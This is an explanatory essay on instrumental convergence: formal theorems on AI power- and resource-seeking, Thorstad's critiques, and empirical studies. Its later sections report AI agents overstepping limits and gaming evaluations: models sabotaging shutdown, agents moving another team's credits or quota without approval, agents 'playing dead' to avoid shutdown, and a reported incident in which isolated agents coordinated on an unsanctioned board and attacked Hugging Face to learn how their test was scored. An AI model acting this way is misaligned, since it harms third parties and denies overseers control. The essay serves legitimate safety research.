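Relabelling outcomes can hide the fact that an extra option adds nothing new. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent that goes up gets a lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An agent that goes down can choose between the same lottery with the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2 swapped and another that favours outcome 2 even more. Going down gives the agent more power by permuted inclusion. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and every agent with the opposite preference goes down,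 so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

### When power cannot be ranked

All four definitions leave some choices unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of every possible decision tree can be even weakly convergent.

The proof uses two kinds of agent, one easy to please and one hard to please. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one part of the tree, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the other part, it can pick a favourite, which it gets with probability 3/5, and it gets each of the other two with probability 1/5. The easy-to-please agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, so its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the third outcome and 0.8 if it picks a favourite. The hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, so its expected utility is 0.5 if it rules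 out one of the others and 0.6 if it picks its favourite.

Nearly all agents choose the first part of the tree if nearly all are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow both populations, so neither part can count as more powerful for a random agent. To predict the choice, we would have to know something about where the agents' goals came from.

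The regional model can't always rank resources either, as with the unit of fuel and the refinery. But it starts with a particular utility function, so it can still determine which of the two an agent with that function will choose.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could gain more power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent could do better without it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with probabilities. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, unless trying would require large sacrifices or they expect to do very well without it. In a world of many competing powers, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other ways of life, convergence may be of little use for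 predicting what AI systems will do.

Tarsney's agents can also gain power without taking it from anybody. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Turner and colleagues similarly leave open when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. In the regional model, by contrast, fuel that the agent takes from h is no longer available to the people in h. This makes the regional model more specialised than the others and more directly relevant to the fear that prompted all this work.

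| Result | Setting | Goals covered | What the agent seeks | Conclusion | Are resources explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Theorems 2 and 3 | Separate regions that share a pool of resources, with nothing left to chance | Every utility function that meets the theorems' conditions | Resources from region h | Every optimal strategy takes some | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues | Markov decision processes with finitely many states | All permutations of any reward function, counted equally | Open options | Keeping more options open is optimal for at least as many permutations, if the options have the right symmetry | No, accumulation is a conjecture |
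| Gallow | Single and sequential decisions in which each action has its own outcomes | Independent random desires, symmetric around a common average | Less left to chance, more choices later, unchanged desires | Modest biases, and none towards resources in general | No |
| Tarsney | Finite decision trees with chance | Random utility functions from any distribution that treats outcomes alike and rules none out | A wider range of lotteries | More power is likelier or certain to attract the agent under some definitions, but no definition ranks every choice | No, though they may widen the range |

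## What do critics say the theorems fail to show?

People usually cite formal results on power-seeking to support a much larger argument, that AI systems may permanently take control of the world from people. In a 2024 paper, Thorstad accepts the proofs in the regional model but argues that they fall well short of what the larger argument needs.

### Three claims about resources

Thorstad takes the larger argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its first premises are that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents and there will be strong incentives to do so. The next is that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy. The remaining premises are that some of the latter will seek power over people, on a scale that disempowers humanity, and that this would be a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is supposed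 to support the middle steps, but Thorstad thinks the term covers three claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Thorstad's name | Claim | What the theorems contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals | In the model, extra resources never lower an agent's best score and sometimes raise it |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things | Every agent that meets the conditions of Theorem 2 or 3 takes something from region h, but nobody knows how many agents meet them |
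| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | No general result |

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people pursue money in this mild way, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

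The regional model can represent such scruples, as the earlier example of the untouched deposit showed. The theorems address the second claim directly, showing that any agent that meets their conditions will take something. They do not show that a "wide range" of agents meets those conditions, so Thorstad is right that they establish none of the three claims as he words them. The third claim also requires the agent to take a large amount, and the theorems guarantee only one non-null action.

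Tarsney points out that this critique mainly identifies a lack of support for the claim that AI agents will seek power, and is not an argument that they won't. In his own outline of the larger argument, building highly capable agents is already dangerous if agents with most goals tend to seek power by default and developers can't be very confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. This doesn't require showing that most agents would go as far as disempowering humanity. But it does require the default tendency, which the regional theorems do not establish by themselves, and Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

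### Errors in Thorstad's restatement

Thorstad restates the three theorems in his own notation. His Theorem 1 is slightly stronger than the original because it specifies the optimal strategy that takes the resources, but his Theorem 2 contains a mistake. Theorem 2 starts with the best strategy that has only null actions in region h, then adds a cheap lunch in h and changes nothing elsewhere. If this raises the agent's utility, every optimal strategy has a non-null action in h.

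Changing only what an indifferent agent does in h can never raise its utility, because the other regions go through the same states as before and the state of h doesn't affect its utility. In the fuel example, the best plan without the deposit is to halt on the building site. If the agent sticks to that plan and also mines h, it gains a unit of fuel that it never uses and still scores 0. The restated theorem is true only because no case can meet its condition. In the original theorem, the plan for the other regions can change too, so the agent can build with the fuel.

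Thorstad also compares the agent's options with plans "beginning with no resources". The original comparison is with plans that use no additional resources, so the agent can still use what it already has. An agent that starts with its own unit of fuel can score 10 without touching h. If we corrected the first mistake but kept Thorstad's comparison, the theorem would wrongly imply that this agent must mine.

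The third difference is that he adds up utility over time instead of scoring only the final state. This is harmless for an indifferent agent, because it is indifferent to h at every step, but it affects Theorem 3. Suppose the agent values a full deposit at 6 and a building at 10, and the plan runs to step 2. In the original model, mining and building scores 10 and leaving the deposit alone scores 6, so the agent mines, as Theorem 3 predicts. If utility adds up over time, leaving the deposit alone earns 6 at each of steps 0, 1 and 2, or 18 in total. Mining at step 0 and building at step 1 earns 6 at step 0 and 10 at step 2, or 16 in total, so the agent leaves the deposit alone even though it values the building more. To guarantee that it mines, the gain elsewhere would have to exceed 12, because mining can lose the agent 6 at each of two steps.

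Thorstad's objections don't depend on any of this. Just before his formal version of Theorem 2, he correctly describes the theorem in words, as showing that agents will take resources from a region they are indifferent to if this lets them gain more elsewhere. He directs his five challenges at that description and at what Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer from it.

### A claim about trade-offs

Thorstad's first challenge, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the larger argument needs. He reads Benson-Tilsen and Soares as arguing that a superintelligent agent will probably find some option it prefers that drains resources from the region where people live. He finds this neither surprising nor threatening, since most decision-makers should sometimes move resources from one place to another. It would be threatening if the option drained enough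 to disempower humanity permanently, but he finds no argument for that.

Thorstad adds that philosophers have discussed such trade-offs for decades. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Philosophers who reject this conclusion have proposed remedies, such as absolute limits on what one may do to people, or giving extra weight to the interests of whoever is worst off. Thorstad asks why a superintelligence couldn't use the same remedies.

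One reply is that the philosophers ask what an agent ought to do, while the theorems concern what an agent with a given utility function will do. A convincing argument that draining h is wrong does not change what an agent does if its utility function gives that wrongness no weight. The remedies also fit the two options that Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave to designers, which are to avoid building a pure maximiser, as an absolute limit does, or to give a maximiser better goals, such as extra weight for the worst off. That extra weight helps people only if the agent measures how well off a region is by how its people are doing.

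This reply defends the theorems as advice to designers but barely addresses the first challenge. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to acquire resources. To support that claim, they would need evidence about what agents will value, but their model takes those values as given.

### Intelligence without morality

Thorstad repeats an objection others had made, which he discusses as the "wise fool" problem. The arguments assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity against active resistance but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so. Preferences as crude as those in the Bit Universe, where the agent just wants more 1s, would need explaining in a superintelligence, and one with more sophisticated preferences could resist harmful trade-offs.

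Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the regional model. Thorstad's general complaint is about simple forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but the agent in the regional model doesn't learn. Its preferences don't have to be simple either, because its utility for a region can be any function of the region's state.

The stronger reply is that an agent can understand a reason without acting on it. The agent in the model could predict exactly how the people in h would suffer, and even what a moral philosopher would say about it, but if its utility function gave those facts no weight, its best plan would be the same. A sophisticated agent could adopt a philosopher's remedy, but it would do so only if the remedy scored higher by its existing utility function. The theorems can't show whether the kind of training that produces moral understanding also tends to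 produce moral concern, so that part of the challenge remains open.

Thorstad makes a similar distinction when he challenges the claim that a superintelligence would be amoral. He cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, and argues that we should not assume a superintelligence will lack moral understanding. He accepts that its moral motivation may be imperfect, as his own is, but says that a catastrophe requires motivation so deficient that the agent would permanently disempower humanity.

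The agent in Theorem 2 is deficient in moral motivation, since it doesn't care about anything in h, but the agent in Theorem 3 need not be. Suppose 1,000 people live in h, and its resources could save 2,000 people in another region. An agent that values every life equally will take the resources, because it saves 2,000 lives and loses at most 1,000. Many philosophers would say that this agent acts wrongly, but it doesn't lack moral motivation.

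Thorstad replies that if the trade-off in such cases isn't wrong, it may not be an existential catastrophe, since some recent definitions count only bad outcomes as catastrophes. This reply changes only what the outcome is called, because the thousand people in h die whether or not it counts as a catastrophe.

### What designers could do

Thorstad's other two challenges concern the people who build the agent. He complains that theorems of this kind make no assumptions about designers, and so show what could happen if nobody used any judgment. In the Bit Universe, designers presumably set the weights on the regions, and they could give a large weight to h, the region where people live. The agent would then want to move resources into h, which he says is not obviously bad.

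To protect the inhabitants of h, the designers must give h a large enough weight and also choose the right thing to put the weight on. In the earlier example, an agent with a weight of 2 on h turned the inhabitants' 0110 into 1111 because its utility counted 1s. Suppose its utility for h instead counts the bits that match 0110. With the same one 1 and seven 0s elsewhere, each bit it burns in h now removes one match. The totals are the same as in the earlier table for four 1s, so the agent leaves h exactly as it is if the weight is above 1. Designers can therefore protect the inhabitants if they know what the inhabitants want and can write it into the utility function.

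The main disagreement is over how hard it would be to give h a large weight outside the Bit Universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and cite other work in support. Thorstad correctly objects that their theorems do not establish this. But his view that designers could easily give h a large weight is convincing only for a universe made of bits, where four bits can represent what people want.

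The last challenge concerns threat durability, because a danger matters less if it is easy to fix. Besides familiar remedies such as bounded utility, Thorstad suggests having the agent estimate γ, the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic. The agent could then multiply the act's utility by γ or γ², or ignore any act whose γ falls below a threshold.

Suppose leaving region h alone is worth 10 to the agent, with a γ of 1, and stripping it is worth 1 million, with a γ of 0.001. Multiplying by γ reduces the million to 1,000, so the agent still strips the region. It leaves the region alone if the multiplier is γ², which reduces the million to 1. But if stripping h were worth 100 million, it would score 100 even with γ², and the agent would strip it. Unless utility has an upper limit, a large enough gain can always overcome the multiplier. A threshold avoids this problem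 by ruling out the act whatever the gain.

However, a threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of γ. An agent that compares billions of plans will probably find some catastrophic ones that it has wrongly rated as harmless, and it will choose one of them if that plan scores highest. The agent might also split a catastrophic plan into small acts, each of which people would accept.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares can reply that such fixes are what they recommend. An agent that ignores its highest-scoring plan because people would object is no longer simply maximising its utility function. MIRI's announcement proposed designing agents that violate the model's assumptions, so that they avoid dangerous behaviour even without the right goals. A fix doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe what happens without one. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that it was not yet at all clear how to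 build such systems reliably. Thorstad can reasonably ask for a separate argument for that claim, because the model doesn't measure how hard a fix would be.

### The critique after 2024

Thorstad's 2026 paper continues the general argument but leaves out the regional model and concentrates on Turner and colleagues' model. A footnote offers a longer version on request, which includes the case against Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The paper keeps the objections about premise shifting and threat durability, and adds the objection, covered earlier, that we learn little about an agent's behaviour from permutations of its values.

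The 2026 paper also examines an informal argument that developers will deploy misaligned agents, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and that such agents would probably disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, so the argument requires much worse misalignment. The agent might care far too little about human disempowerment, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting", or value another goal so much that what it could achieve there would outweigh disempowerment, which he calls "rapid swamping".

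These two failures correspond to the two sides of the inequality in Theorem 3:

U(b) − u > Δuₕ

Underweighting makes the right-hand side too small, and swamping makes the left-hand side too large. Thorstad doesn't draw this connection, but the theorem he leaves out gives a level of misalignment at which an agent with a suitable cheap lunch will certainly take something from h.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce agents this badly misaligned. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused, and said that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. The reply shows that a system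 trained on human language need not interpret an instruction as literally as Russell's machine does. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do if it could run the trials.

### Can a theorem prove instrumental convergence?

On LessWrong, the forum that published Neyer's critique, the paper drew a more basic objection to the word "proved". The objection was that instrumental convergence is a hypothesis about how real agents behave, so no theorem can prove it. A theorem can show only that something like convergence happens in a toy model. How much the result would change with a different model, and how closely the model resembles reality, are separate questions.

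This objection is correct, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly limit their claims to cases where such simple models apply. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say the model can be used to "validate" Omohundro's intuitions. Someone can accept the objection and still expect convergence in most reasonable models, and think that this tells us something about real agents. Mathematics can help determine whether convergence holds in most reasonable models, and it has already shown that the theorems don't need additive utility. Finding out whether this tells us something about real agents requires evidence about real systems.

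### Destroying the producers

Neyer worries that an agent might destroy something it needs by mistake. That risk depends on what the agent counts as part of itself. An AI in a data centre depends on a power plant, so it has a reason to count the plant. Neyer asks whether it would also count the plant's workers, and suggests that where its dependencies end may be too hard to compute. The AI may destroy itself if it counts too little, and it gives up some resources it could have used if it counts too much.

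Suppose an agent would gain 10 by stripping a town, but would lose 100 if the townspeople turned out to be keeping its power plant running. It leaves the town alone if it thinks the chance of that is above 10 per cent. But if the agent can watch the plant for a week and find out who keeps it running, it may learn that it does not need most of the townspeople, and its doubt would then no longer protect them.

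Aaro Salosensaari, a commenter on Neyer's essay, pointed out that ignorance can also make an AI more dangerous. An AI that doesn't understand where data centres come from might copy itself onto all of them, run out of computing power, and damage people's ability to build more. An AI that needs people might also still mistreat them. Richard Ngo noted that many rulers had met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people. Neyer came to accept that an AI might keep people alive only until it could replace them, and suggested that a sealed, fully automated data centre that repairs itself would be a warning sign to watch for.

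### Is the result trivial?

Thorstad finds the theorems plausible "but not especially novel". He writes that everyone already knew an AI that cared nothing for humanity would not treat it well. As a comparison, he says he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had conceded that their theorems would seem trivial to some readers, and said the model "is not intended to be surprising". They built it to define convergent instrumental goals precisely enough to test arguments about them.

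The theorems counter some arguments, such as Tipler's claim that abundant resources elsewhere would protect people. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares also cite Steven Pinker and Mark Pagel, who saw no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values. The theorems do not counter that view, because they assume an agent's values without showing where those values come from.

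## Do trained AI systems behave like the agent in the model?

The agent in the regional model finds the best feasible strategy without effort, and it chooses from outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares name both properties as limits of their model, and no existing AI system has either one.

### An agent that never has to think

No system can exactly maximise expected utility in a realistic environment. A van driver with sixty towns to visit could take them in more orders than there are atoms in the observable universe, and most problems are harder than planning a route. Practical systems therefore rely on rules of thumb and approximations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their theorems may have little bearing on which plans such a system will find. They still think that if an exact maximiser would take a region's resources, a powerful enough approximate maximiser very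 likely would too, provided it could work out how.

We can say how good the approximation must be. Suppose an agent always gets within ε of the best possible score. By the argument for Theorem 3, a strategy with only null actions in region i falls short of the best by more than ε if

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ + ε

so the agent must take something from i. In the fuel example, an agent that is indifferent to h and always gets within 4 of the best score has to put up the building, and therefore has to mine. But if stripping Earth would add only a billionth to what an AI could achieve, as Christiano estimated, an AI that fell short of perfection by a millionth might strip Earth or might never get round to it. The theorems say least about limited agents where the gain is small.

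Limited computation can also make resources more attractive. The agent in the model already knows what every strategy leads to, so it does not need computers to think with. Minsky's machine consumes the Earth to search for a proof, but the agent in the model would not do this because it would know the proof at the start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version of the model with limited agents might reveal new convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power or becoming more rational.

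### An agent that cannot die

The agent in the model has no body or computer in any region, so nothing that happens in the universe can destroy it, and it has no reason to protect itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call self-preservation "somewhat awkward" to analyse for this reason. They suggest a rule that once certain regions enter certain states, the agent can take only actions that have no effect. To represent faster thinking, they suggest letting the agent act only once every hundred steps unless it acquires certain resources. They admit that these devices are ad hoc.

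The first device also breaks the rule that regions affect each other only through the pool. A modeller could try to keep that rule by treating control as a resource. Suppose the agent's computer is in region c and returns one control signal for each step it runs, and the agent needs both a signal and fuel to build. Even an agent that does not value the computer for its own sake must then draw on c, and self-preservation becomes a case of Theorem 2. But the pool keeps everything and has no location where anyone could attack it, so the agent could store up signals, let the computer fail and carry on building.

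An AI system on a real computer depends on parts of the world that both it and people can change. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point to two frameworks that might place the agent inside its environment, one by Orseau and Ring and one by Fallenstein and Taylor, but say it is not clear how to extend the model.

### Training produces a policy, not a utility function

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, first so that it predicts text well and then so that responses with high rewards become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns each input into probabilities for the next piece of output. This training does not require the language model to assign utilities to states of the world or to compare whole strategies. A system that earned high rewards in training may not have learned to pursue reward, or any other single quantity.

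Any system's behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other, so calling a system a maximiser predicts nothing by itself. The theorems are informative only if the system's behaviour fits a utility function that ignores some regions. Whether that function is a sum over regions matters much less, since versions of the theorems hold when it is not.

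Suppose one robot refills its tank from the nearest deposit whenever the tank is half empty, and another never touches a deposit that its owner has not assigned to it. The first will take fuel even when it cannot use it, and the second will leave fuel even when it badly needs it. Neither weighs the benefit of using the fuel elsewhere against the loss to the region it comes from. Watching the first robot refill once would not show whether it was following a fixed rule or carrying out a plan.

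### Carrying the results over to trained agents

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) try to prove results about power-seeking that apply to trained agents, which need not be even approximately optimal. They replace optimality with a weaker condition, "retargetability". Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable towards a set of options if rearranging its goal can switch its choice to that set. If each goal that leads it to choose the alternative has several such rearrangements, then most rearrangements lead it to choose the set. Agents are often easier to retarget towards options that keep them running, because there are more of those options.

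*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies this to goals that an agent might learn. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

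Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose that carrying on gives it access to nine rooms, and it can stay in any of them for as long as it likes. It collects a room's reward repeatedly, but the reward for shutdown only once. If a patient agent still prefers to shut down, its goal must give shutdown a higher reward than any room. Swapping the shutdown reward with any one room's reward produces a goal for which the agent carries on. None of these states occurred in training, so all nine swapped goals fit the training as well as the original did. For each training-compatible goal that leads the agent to shut down, there are therefore at least nine that lead it to carry on. With n such rooms, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

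The proof depends on a list of assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar set out themselves:

- the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function;
- training picks that goal at random from the compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative;
- the agent cares enough about later rewards;
- it can't get back from the new situation to any state it met in training.

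The result depends mostly on the assumption that training picks at random among the goals that fit it. Two goals can fit the training equally well without being equally likely, and a network usually treats a new situation much as it treated similar ones. Counting swapped goals is also open to Thorstad's Dreamland objection. The result depends too on its assumption about negative rewards, because an agent that receives a negative reward at every step until it shuts down has a reason to shut down at once. The result is about shutdown, so it does not show that a trained agent would take resources.

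*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argued that a system with harmful goals would behave well in training if it predicted penalties for behaving badly. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the harmful goals that led it to behave well. The argument assumes that the system already has these goals and understands its situation, so it better explains how they might persist than how they would arise.

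Krakovna later studied the opposite case, in which the new situation differs only slightly from the old one. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with an agent that does not resist shutdown and ask whether a small change could make it resist. They prove that, for nearly optimal agents, a small enough change raises an upper limit on the expected time before shutdown by only one step. The exception is an agent that can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Even a tiny change can then remove this guarantee.

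Gunter and colleagues instead treat a language model as a fixed policy with no reward function. They put an upper limit on how quickly its probability of shutting down can fall as its inputs move away from those in testing. Their approach is closer to how language models work, but it requires developers to know that the model was safe to begin with. Together, the two papers suggest that testing is more informative when conditions in use resemble those in the test, but experiments are still needed to find out how actual systems behave.

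### What would count as evidence?

An AI system might take extra computing time because it misread its instructions, copied a common pattern from its training data or did what somebody told it to do, so the behaviour alone does not confirm the theorem. Several studies have shown that models can acquire resources when researchers prompt them to, but this does not show that models are inclined to do so.

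It would be much better evidence if the system took the same resource under many different assigned goals, took it more often when it was more useful, and left it alone when it was useless, even if taking it was just as easy. An experiment might give an agent twenty different jobs, ten of which would go better with more computing, and leave unassigned computing quota within its reach. An agent that took quota out of habit would do so in all twenty jobs, while one that reasoned instrumentally would do so mainly in the ten where more computing helped.

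A model's confusion about its instructions can look much like an instrumental goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes tests with simple maths tasks in which models sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates. A follow-up analysis suggested that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour.

### An experiment with shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven office-style tasks for AI agents working at a computer terminal. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut that the prompt does not mention. In one task, the agent has to keep a team's cloud services from slowing down as the team's budget runs out. The approved tools let the agent scale services back or ask for an extension, but it can also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Another task lets the agent use an account with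 a larger quota of computing time than its own. Others concern shutdown controls, maintenance rules and hidden notes, so only some of the shortcuts involve taking resources.

They ran ten models three times on each task under eight sets of conditions, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had 168 runs each and never took it. The table gives the rates for four of the eight sets of conditions, with 210 runs in each.

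| Is the shortcut allowed? | Is the approved route open? | Is the shortcut useful? | Runs in which the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.9% |
| No | No | Yes | 17.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the theorem. The agents had permission in both, and they almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped. Telling them that success was critical did not change the rate. In the blocked condition, the rate was 15.7 percentage points above the baseline.

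Theorem 2 helps to interpret these figures. While the approved route is open, an agent that cares only about finishing can get full marks without the shortcut, just as an agent with a second fuel deposit can leave the first alone. Once the route is blocked, that agent would have to take the shortcut whenever it could. The models took it in fewer than one run in five. Some may have failed to find it, but others saw it and refused. When the budget was 500 credits short, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In the same position, GLM-5.1 moved the 500 credits it needed from the other team, as a satiated agent would.

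Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also used AI models to review the 86 positive runs. In 83 of them, the review supported the view that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the approved route first. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers ran the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the approved route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy had the same effect.

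This is good evidence that usefulness affects what some current models do. It is weaker evidence of convergence, because each task has its own shortcut and nobody tested whether agents with different goals would take the same resource. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and of those three, only the budget task involves taking resources from someone else. The quota task is one of the four that produced the other 13. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

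The low rates could be misleading if models behaved well because they suspected a test. A search of the transcripts found only 11 clear signs of suspicion, though a model might suspect a test without writing it down. A 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues also found low rates in realistic situations where agents could acquire resources or protect themselves, but the rates changed a lot when short additions to the prompt encouraged the agent to act independently.

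### Does more training make a model more like a maximiser?

If reinforcement learning pushes systems towards maximising, one might expect instrumental behaviour to grow as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The last stage of training rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to maths problems. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 successive versions the same 76 test items, and another AI model judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

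The rate rose from 25.0 to 38.2 per cent after the model learned from preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1 per cent early in the final stage, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. A preliminary comparison with a larger model also found a fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

This counts against a steady rise, at least for these models. The exact rates are less reliable, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only about 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have been cut off before reaching a conclusion, which could lower the measured rate without any change in what the models would do.

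The test provides little evidence about whether models take resources. Its six categories include a model evading shutdown, hacking and running copies of itself, but not resource acquisition as such. The test also measures what a model writes when someone describes a situation to it, so there are no actual resources for the model to take.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to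 be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

This fits instrumental reasoning, because the agents sought access to another company's systems to get a passing score. Many of them had also mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so the intended route was blocked, as it was in the office experiment's condition with the most shortcuts. But the incident had no comparison group of agents for whom the access was useless, and all the agents had been assigned much the same goal. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. METR did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, so we cannot tell from its findings whether the agents were weighing up plans or repeating something that training had rewarded.
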